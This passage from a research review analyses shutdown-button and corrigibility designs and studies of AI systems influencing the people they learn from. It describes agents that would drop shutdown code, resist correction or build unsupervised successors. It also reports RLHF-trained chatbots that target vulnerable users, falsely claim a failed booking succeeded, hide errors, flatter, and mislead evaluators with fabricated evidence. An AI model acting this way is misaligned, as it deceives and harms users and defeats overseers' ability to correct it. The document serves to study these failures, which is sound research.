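| Obeys the button | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 10 |
| Ignores the button | 10.01 | 0 | 10.01 − 0 = 10.01 | **10.01** |

The agent prefers the software that ignores the button, however likely a press is. The correction makes up for everything the agent loses under U_S and adds the extra 0.01. By Theorem 6, this holds for any gain in normal work, however small, and any loss in shutdown, however large. Severely penalizing machines that don't stop makes no difference, because the correction cancels the penalty too.

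Soares and colleagues trace the failure to a conflict between two of their desiderata. Before the shutdown button is pressed, they want the agent to behave exactly like a U_N-maximiser, which would take the extra 0.01. They also want the agent to pass its shutdown behaviour on to whatever it builds, which means giving something up. They ask how much it should give up. The answer can't be any amount, since the agent might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

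They add that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, but don't explain how. Armstrong's agent may still dismantle the button if it needs the parts.

The same reasoning applies to successors and subagents. Omohundro expects systems to protect their goals by making copies or proxy agents and spreading them across different places. A system whose working goal is U_N will build helpers that serve U_N well, and will give them shutdown code only if doing so does not lower U_N. A shutdown button on the original machine then controls a shrinking share of the work. Omohundro thinks such systems would usually still try to preserve themselves, because they would be more certain of their own commitment to the goal than of anyone else's.

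### Which designs an agent would keep

The naive compound is one fixed function over whole histories, so a realistic agent has no reason to replace it. If the chance of a press is 50%, the agent also keeps the obedient software, which scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7, while the alternative scores about 5. It would drop the shutdown code for a gain of 0.01 only if the chance of a press were below about 0.25%. But when shutdown is worth less than normal work, the agent has a reason to make a press as unlikely as it can. If it gets the chance below that level, it will drop the code too.

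**Indifference.** An indifferent agent keeps its correction only while it has no incentive to remove it. A bribe of six cars was enough to make Holtman's agent delete the correction. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest subtracting slightly less than the full amount, which would leave the agent with slightly more reward and so give it a small reason to keep the correction. Hudson's agent considers only its immediate score, so it gains nothing from a rewrite that would raise its score later. This protection lasts only as long as the agent stays short-sighted, so it isn't available to an agent that makes long plans.

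An agent with fixed weights of 0.75 on normal work and 0.25 on shutdown keeps the obedient software, which scores 8.5 against about 7.5. It would give up the full 4 for shutdown only in exchange for a gain of more than 1.33 in normal work. But it has a reason to change the weighting rule. Suppose an alarm sounds before 90% of presses and in 10% of the cases without one. In advance, the formula gives "alarm and press" a weight of 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.225 and "alarm and no press" a weight of 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.075. The agent would like its later self to weight shutdown at 0.75 when the alarm sounds, but the rule resets the weight to 0.25. So it would rewrite the rule to make the weights respond to evidence. This change is mild because the total weight on a press stays at 0.25 whatever the agent does.

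**Counterfactual learning** holds up best when the agent can modify itself. The agent's target depends on what people would have said under the default policy, which it can't alter, so it gains nothing by deleting or steering the learning process. It also has a reason to build successors with the same target. But it will protect a badly chosen default policy just as firmly. For example, a child built to follow what its mother would have said would resist a designer who later decided that the father's answer was the right one. Everitt and colleagues' hybrid, which ignores future changes to its own learning process, would allow that correction but leave the process unprotected.

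In an assistance game, the robot's objective never changes, so deleting its ability to learn would only throw away useful evidence. A robot that reasons by Bayes's rule therefore keeps that ability, but it also keeps its prior and its model of how people behave, including any mistakes in them. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction, whose programmers expect to be able to express their dissatisfaction if it behaves badly. The agent would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging them. The robot has a reason to keep its off switch only while human decisions still give it information. An agent that can rewrite itself would also need a reason to keep the small shutdown module that Carey proposed.

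Compounding, counterfactual learning and assistance games are stable under self-modification for the same reason: each gives the agent one fixed standard and treats new evidence as an input to it. This stability is desirable if the standard is right, but people wanted a button or a learning process because they expected to get the standard wrong.

### Ranking correction above the task

One response is to make openness to correction part of the standard itself. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by the computer scientist Aran Nayebi, begins with an impossibility result. It considers environments that contain three things:

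- an off action that is worth 0 from then on
- an action that permanently replaces all rewards with a constant more than twice the normal maximum
- catastrophes that the reward function wrongly scores above zero.

No agent that maximises a single stream of reward can meet all the 2015 desiderata across such environments.

Nayebi's alternative adds up five separate utilities with decreasing weights. In order, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. For example, if the weights are 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 and the task utility is between −1 and 1, acting without approval changes the first term from 7 to −7, a loss of 14. Waiting already leaves the switch intact, so the agent could gain only from the last three terms. That gain is at most 8 + 3 + 2 = 13, which is less than the loss, so the agent waits.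 Theorem 1 proves this for a single round, even if the human makes mistakes.

Theorem 3 extends the result to several rounds, imperfectly learned utilities and agents that create other agents, but its conditions are very demanding. The margin for the low-impact term can't exceed its weight, α₄, and must exceed a quantity greater than 8α₄ × γ/(1 − γ). This is possible only if γ is below 1/9, which means that the agent values the next round less than a ninth as much as the present one. The bound on the probability of failure also contains the sum 1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + …, with one term for each round. With γ at 0.1, this multiplies the error by 11,111 after five rounds. The guarantee therefore covers very short-sighted agents with tiny errors, and provides little assurance about an agent that plans a long project.

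The theorem doesn't show that the agent would choose to pass its values on, either. Nayebi defines the action that creates a subagent so that the subagent inherits all five utilities, and in practice he would build this inheritance into the system. Soares and colleagues had instead asked for a utility function that gives the agent its own reason to create obedient successors.

Nayebi also considers an agent that someone has hacked, so nobody can rely on its original values. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any computer program P, one can build an agent that does something catastrophic if P halts and otherwise does nothing. A program that could check every agent could therefore also decide whether any P halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

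The proof doesn't rule out verifying a particular design, or checking behaviour over a limited period. Nayebi shows that a check over a fixed number of steps can run efficiently, and that a developer can prove the result without revealing the model's weights. But an agent that changes itself after the last inspected step would still pass. Theorem 16 has no such time limit, because it concerns what a realistic agent would choose to become. However, it applies only to an agent that plans perfectly and understands every change it could make to itself.

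## When the agent can change the people it learns from

In an assistance game, the cooking robot gains nothing by paying its owner to say "soup", because the payment can't change what the owner wants. But people's wishes can change. Suppose the robot could instead praise soup for a week until its owner wanted it, which would also lower the robot's score by 0.5. The owner would then say "soup" truthfully, and the robot would be right to believe it. If the robot scores dinner by what the owner wants at dinner time, praising soup is worth 10 − 0.5 = 9.5, while asking is worth 6.3, so the robot praises soup. If it scores dinner by what the owner wanted a week earlier, praising soup is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 = 4.5, so it asks.

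Better evidence about the owner can't determine which score is right. Even if the robot knew exactly what the owner wanted before the praise and what they want after it, it would still need a rule for which of the two sets of preferences to score by.

### Reward functions that the agent can move

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, build this problem into a formal model. At each step there is a state of the world, s, and a state of the person's mind, θ. The agent's action a can change both, with probabilities

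T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including those where the person is in a different state of mind. Unlike in an assistance game, θ also includes beliefs and moods, because current methods for learning what people want can't cleanly separate these from preferences.

In the paper's main example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, and doing nothing returns him to his ordinary self. His two selves score the actions as follows:

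| Judged by | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's ordinary self | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Bob starts as his ordinary self. Suppose the system adds up the rewards that Bob would report at each step. Over three steps, doing nothing scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing him conspiracy theories scores −100 at the first step but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who reports 100 at each of the next two, so the total is 100. The system therefore changes Bob. Over two steps it would leave him alone, because doing nothing would score 20 and changing him would score 0.

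Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases where a person has two possible states of mind and cannot return from the second to the first. If the person's long-run average reward would be higher after the change than it could be without it, every optimal policy causes the change once the agent plans far enough ahead.

Making an agent plan less far ahead doesn't reliably reduce manipulation. Clickbait gets a click now but makes users trust later recommendations less. A recommender that maximizes only the next click therefore serves clickbait, while one that optimizes over a longer horizon has an incentive to avoid it. According to Carroll and colleagues, YouTube explored longer horizons partly to reduce clickbait.

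Under one definition, a policy influences someone if it makes the person's states of mind develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. Unlike the incentives in a causal influence diagram, this definition includes influence that is a side effect.

### Eight answers to "whose judgement counts?"

If the agent's utility function covers whole histories, including the person's states of mind, the agent has one fixed function to maximise, like Dewey's value learner with F. The designer still has to choose that function, and Carroll and colleagues compare eight choices.

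| Notion of alignment | Whose judgement scores a step | Choice for Bob over three steps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at that moment | Change him | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Change him | Ignores every earlier objection |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Do nothing | Can lock in a view the person would have outgrown |
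| Natural shifts | What the person would have thought at that moment without the AI | Do nothing | Gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at that moment, but the AI may not alter how their mind develops | Do nothing | May leave the AI little to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Do nothing | Serves clickbait, and can't plan |
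| Privileged reward | One state of mind that the designer considers correct | Depends on the designer's choice | The designer has to know which one is correct |
| ParetoUD | Every state of mind the person could reach | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward is the most permissive. Even with a single step, changing Bob scores 100 and leaving him alone scores 10, because the outcome is judged only by Bob as he is afterwards.

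Initial reward looks safe for Bob only because he doesn't start as a conspiracy theorist. If he did, the system would keep him one, and if he drifted back to his ordinary self, it would try to convert him again. Asking him again from time to time doesn't necessarily help, because if he has stayed a conspiracy theorist, he will say he wants to remain one.

An agent that follows people's initial judgement can also change them in ways that their later selves dislike. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. An assistant that follows his initial judgement encourages him until he becomes one. He then hates it, but the assistant keeps encouraging him, even though each step is worth −10 by his new judgement. The natural shifts objective, which uses the judgement he would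 have had if the assistant had done nothing, gives the same result because he would have kept his ambition. The path-specific agents of Farquhar and colleagues belong in this group and have the same weakness.

ParetoUD, the paper's own proposal, avoids this by giving every possible self a veto. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as high as doing nothing under every reachable reward function (the "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability). The agent then picks a qualifying policy that can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another. In Bob's case, his ordinary self vetoes everything except inaction. Selves that only manipulation could produce also get a veto, so the agent wouldn't help someone exercise if that person could be talked into hating exercise.

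Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are tiny and show that each notion can fail, but not how often it would. Other notions are also possible. But the model makes the agent's task easier than it would be in practice, because the agent knows every reward function and exactly how each action changes the person. Uncertainty about either would add to the problem of choosing among the notions.

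Even if Bob's later life really is worth 100 a step to him, defending the system's choice to change him under real-time reward requires two assumptions that philosophers dispute. One is that we can add up a person's rewards over time, and the other is that 100 from one self means the same as 100 from another. Bob's ordinary self could also exaggerate. Over ten steps, he would have to score the first conspiracy theory below −800 to make inaction the better plan. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores, and the two could keep exaggerating indefinitely.

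### Persuasion and manipulation

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates being left alone 10 and a nudge −100. Once energised, she rates being left alone −100 and a nudge 100. Bob's ratings are the same, and the actions move Diana between her two selves in the same way they move Bob between his. Many people would still let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the system to convert Bob. A rule based only on these ratings cannot permit one and forbid the other.

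Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might distinguish the two cases, but doubt that designers could collect all the relevant information from people in practice. The description omits, for example, how the change comes about. The trainer might tell Diana truthfully that a walk usually cheers her up, or tell her falsely that her friends have been laughing at her. Either could produce the numbers above. The model also cannot directly represent people's wishes about how their own minds should change, which its inventors list as a limitation.

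In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) define rational persuasion as influence that is open about its goals, gives people relevant facts and sound reasons, and lets them think these over. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens people's ability to reason, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. By this definition, the process of manipulation is harmful even if it fails or leaves the person better off.

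A test based on outcomes would be easier to state but harder to apply here. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, as Akbulut and colleagues describe it, prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. To decide whether Bob was harmed, we would first have to choose between his view before the agent influenced him and his view afterward.

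A person's approval afterwards can't settle whether an agent's influence on them was legitimate. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries about health makes her more satisfied than reminding her of them. In the end Alice eats badly, feels no guilt and is truly satisfied with her assistant, though her original self would have been horrified. If the assistant had shown her good evidence that her worries were exaggerated, the same satisfaction would look legitimate.

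Judging the process is therefore more useful than judging the outcome, because a designer can object to a lie without first deciding which self is right. Some cases remain hard. An assistant that says only true things can still influence people by choosing which ones to say, and it can't avoid choosing, because nobody can mention every relevant fact. It may also have an undisclosed goal, which would fail the test of openness even if each sentence were fair. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a personalised system gradually shifts its user's wishes towards its own objectives and then appears to serve those wishes. Although this isn't an experimental finding, a check on individual messages could easily miss such a shift.

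### Training can select for influence without a plan

The agents in the theory compare possible futures and choose the one that scores best, but a language model trained on human feedback does not have to do this. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to imitate their ratings, and an algorithm adjusts the first model so that highly rated answers become more likely. If flattery raises the ratings, the model will flatter people more, whether or not it has any internal representation of the person giving the rating.

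The incentive to manipulate is then a property of the training objective. An experiment can show that feedback rewards influencing people and that training produces this behavior, without showing that getting that feedback is the model's goal or that the model predicts its effect on people. Training also reinforces only effects that change the score, so an answer rated today gains no advantage from changing someone's values next year. An agent that plans ahead, however, could pursue that change deliberately.

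Carroll and colleagues place standard RLHF closest to final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it. Any change the answer has made to their beliefs by then affects that judgement.

The main results on this topic are from 2024. The language models they used had at most 27 billion parameters and were much weaker than today's.

### A chatbot that singles out 2% of its users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already been through safety training, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users. The conversations lasted one or two turns, and about 128,000 different openings covered four kinds of use:

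- In therapy-style conversations, users wanted support for a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to encourage it.
- Users who wanted to book a ticket couldn't see that the booking tool had failed. The chatbot learned to claim success or to talk them out of the trip.
- Some users were undecided about trying something harmful. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them much more likely to go ahead.
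- When users asked political questions, the chatbot learned to agree strongly with whatever view they seemed to hold.

These habits appeared within a few rounds of training. In the first experiments, every simulated user could be won over by harmful means, which is unrealistic, especially for therapy. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with mostly sensible users, who rated good advice highly. Even when only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the conversation and encouraged them, while behaving properly with everyone else.

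A calculation with invented ratings shows why so few vulnerable users are enough to make targeting them worthwhile. Suppose the 98% of users who are sensible give 1 for honest advice and 0 for encouragement, and the vulnerable 2% do the reverse. A chatbot that gives everyone honest advice earns an average of 0.98, and one that gives everyone encouragement earns 0.02. A chatbot that can tell the two groups apart and gives each what it prefers earns 1. The gain from targeting shrinks as the vulnerable group gets smaller, but it stays above zero as long as the group has any members.

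Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way. The model usually has no information about the individual who will rate it, so it can learn only what works on raters in general.

The experiment supports the theory's claim that an agent is rewarded for influencing its feedback when it can, and shows that ordinary training is enough for it to learn how. It provides less evidence about changing people's values. The therapy users already wanted encouragement, and the people booking tickets ended up with false beliefs about a booking rather than new wishes. The undecided users are most like Bob, because the chatbot changed what they did and then got better ratings. But the designers had made the harmful choice turn out well for these users, a set-up the designers themselves call unrealistic.

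It is also unclear whether the chatbot was planning. Williams and colleagues let it write out its reasoning before answering, although they had not trained it on written reasoning. It almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what the user had said. In some cases it proposed deceiving users for their own good, which looks like planning. But a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches an answer, so Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion. They also tried training over conversations of up to ten turns. The training was unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly, so the experiment doesn't test the theory's prediction about long horizons.

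The results held for Gemma-2 models of several sizes, but all the users were simulated. Williams and colleagues argue that this matters less than it seems to, because the effect can occur even if only a small minority of real users resemble the simulated ones.

Mixing examples of safe behaviour into the training data reduced the harm only slightly, even when such examples made up 75% of the data. Discarding conversations that a separate model judged harmful often helped, but in some settings it left subtler manipulation that standard tests could miss.

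### Evaluators who approve more wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) did use real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs, and compared each model before and after RLHF. The question-answering model learned from one of two raters trained to imitate people. One imitated general preferences collected on Chatbot Arena, where people compare two models' answers, and the other imitated people judging this particular task. The programming model's reward came from passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests of their own.

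Thirty-five people evaluated the model on the questions, and 10 programming students evaluated it on the code. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, earned more for correct judgements, and didn't know which version of the model they were judging.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers they accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
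| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific ratings | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so nearly all the extra approval went to answers that only looked better. The last column covers problems that both versions got wrong, so it can't be explained by the trained model facing harder problems. The evaluators did not become careless either, since they used the full three minutes on each question for both versions and spent slightly longer on programs written after training. The trained question-answering model argued more consistently for its wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests.

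Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This comparison is the best evidence that the imperfect training signal caused the effect.

The models in the study learned to exploit an imitation of human judgement, and what they learned then worked on human evaluators. That is more worrying than a model that only fools an automatic score, since people would notice and reject nonsense. But the evaluators never supplied the training signal, so nobody observed a model influencing the same people whose approval was shaping it. The models also changed the evaluators' opinions only about a matter of fact, and the evaluators still wanted correct answers after reading the arguments.

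### Ratings from people who see only part of what happened

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, prove that something similar follows even when people rate sensibly, as long as they can't see everything. A person who sees observations o forms a belief B(h | o) about which history h took place, and rates it at the average value of those histories:

Σ_h B(h | o) G(h),

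where G is what each history is really worth to them. Training that assumes the person saw everything will maximise this average instead of G. It rewards looking good.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 6. A failure is worth −5 if the user can see the error messages and −6 if the assistant hides them, because a hidden failure takes longer to repair. When the log shows nothing, the user thinks there is a 90% chance that the assistant never tried, which is worth 0, and a 10% chance that it hid a failure.

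| Policy | Real value | Value to the user who reads the log |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and show errors | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Try, and hide errors | 0 | **2.7** |

To the user, a hidden failure appears to be worth 0.9 × 0 − 0.1 × 6 = −0.6, so the second policy appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors. Training would favor showing them only if the user thought that at least 83% of silent logs hid a failure.

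Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. The opposite fault, *overjustification*, is giving up real value to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who uses a whole weekly meeting to prove how much work they did last week, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. Their main theorem assumes unlimited feedback and that a given history always looks the same to the person. Under these assumptions, if training on appearances leads to a policy that isn't truly optimal, and the truly optimal policy doesn't look best, the learned policy must show at least one of the two faults.

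An obvious repair is to tell the learning algorithm what people can and can't see. In four small simulated cases, the ordinary method never found the best policy, and the corrected method found it in three. Lang and colleagues attributed one of those three successes to luck, because the ratings didn't contain enough information to identify the best policy. If two histories always look the same to people, their ratings can reveal only an average of the two histories' values, and more ratings won't separate them. The correction also needs an accurate model of what each person believes when they see a log, much as an assistance game needs an accurate model of how people answer.

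The theorem applies to any system that maximises such ratings, including one that plans, so it fits the theory better than the two experiments do. However, Lang and colleagues trained no language model, and their simulations used feedback from a synthetic rater. The person they model also has fixed values and gets a distorted view only of events. In that respect, the result is closer to sensor tampering than to Bob's problem.

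### Later work, from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies extend parts of this picture but don't test the whole of it. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) found that models can become misaligned when they compete for the approval of simulated audiences. It leaves open whether feedback from real people would have the same effect, since real people can draw on outside knowledge and punish fabricated claims. Wen and colleagues' evaluators accepted more wrong answers even with the passage in front of them, so people's ability to catch false claims is probably weaker than one would hope when they are short of time.

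*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) studies influence in the other direction, where users deliberately steer a model through their feedback. This only resembles the theory's problem, because here the people are manipulating the learner, but it matters for anyone who hopes to solve that problem by letting users correct a model more freely. The paper also mentions a 2025 OpenAI disclosure that drew attention to *sycophancy*, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear, as a risk of learning from their feedback. Sycophancy in a deployed product fits what Williams and colleagues found, though it is far milder than singling out vulnerable people.

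In the largest of these studies with real people, Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a public policy, finance or health question, then either discussed it with Google's Gemini 3 Pro or read information cards. Afterwards they stated their view again and chose whether to act on it. In one task, money was at stake. In all groups the information favoured one side. Some participants talked to a model instructed to use manipulative techniques, and others talked to one that had a hidden goal but was instructed not to deceive.

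The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and it changed both beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between subjects and between countries. Since the experimenters gave the instructions, the study doesn't show that training gives a model any reason to manipulate. It does support the theory's assumption that a system can change people's views by talking to them.

It is less certain how much personal knowledge would add. Akbulut and colleagues cite two studies on this. Matz and colleagues (2024) found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, while Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring had only small effects and that dense factual content mattered more. The finding about factual content complicates the distinction between persuasion and manipulation, because a one-sided selection of facts can look like an appeal to reason.

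Akbulut and colleagues describe developers responding through testing rather than changes to training. Several companies now refer to manipulation or related behaviour in the documents that accompany new models, and Google published earlier results from these experiments with Gemini 3 Pro. In the experiments, how often the model used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how far it changed people's minds, so penalising those techniques in training might produce a model that sounds more honest but influences its users just as much.
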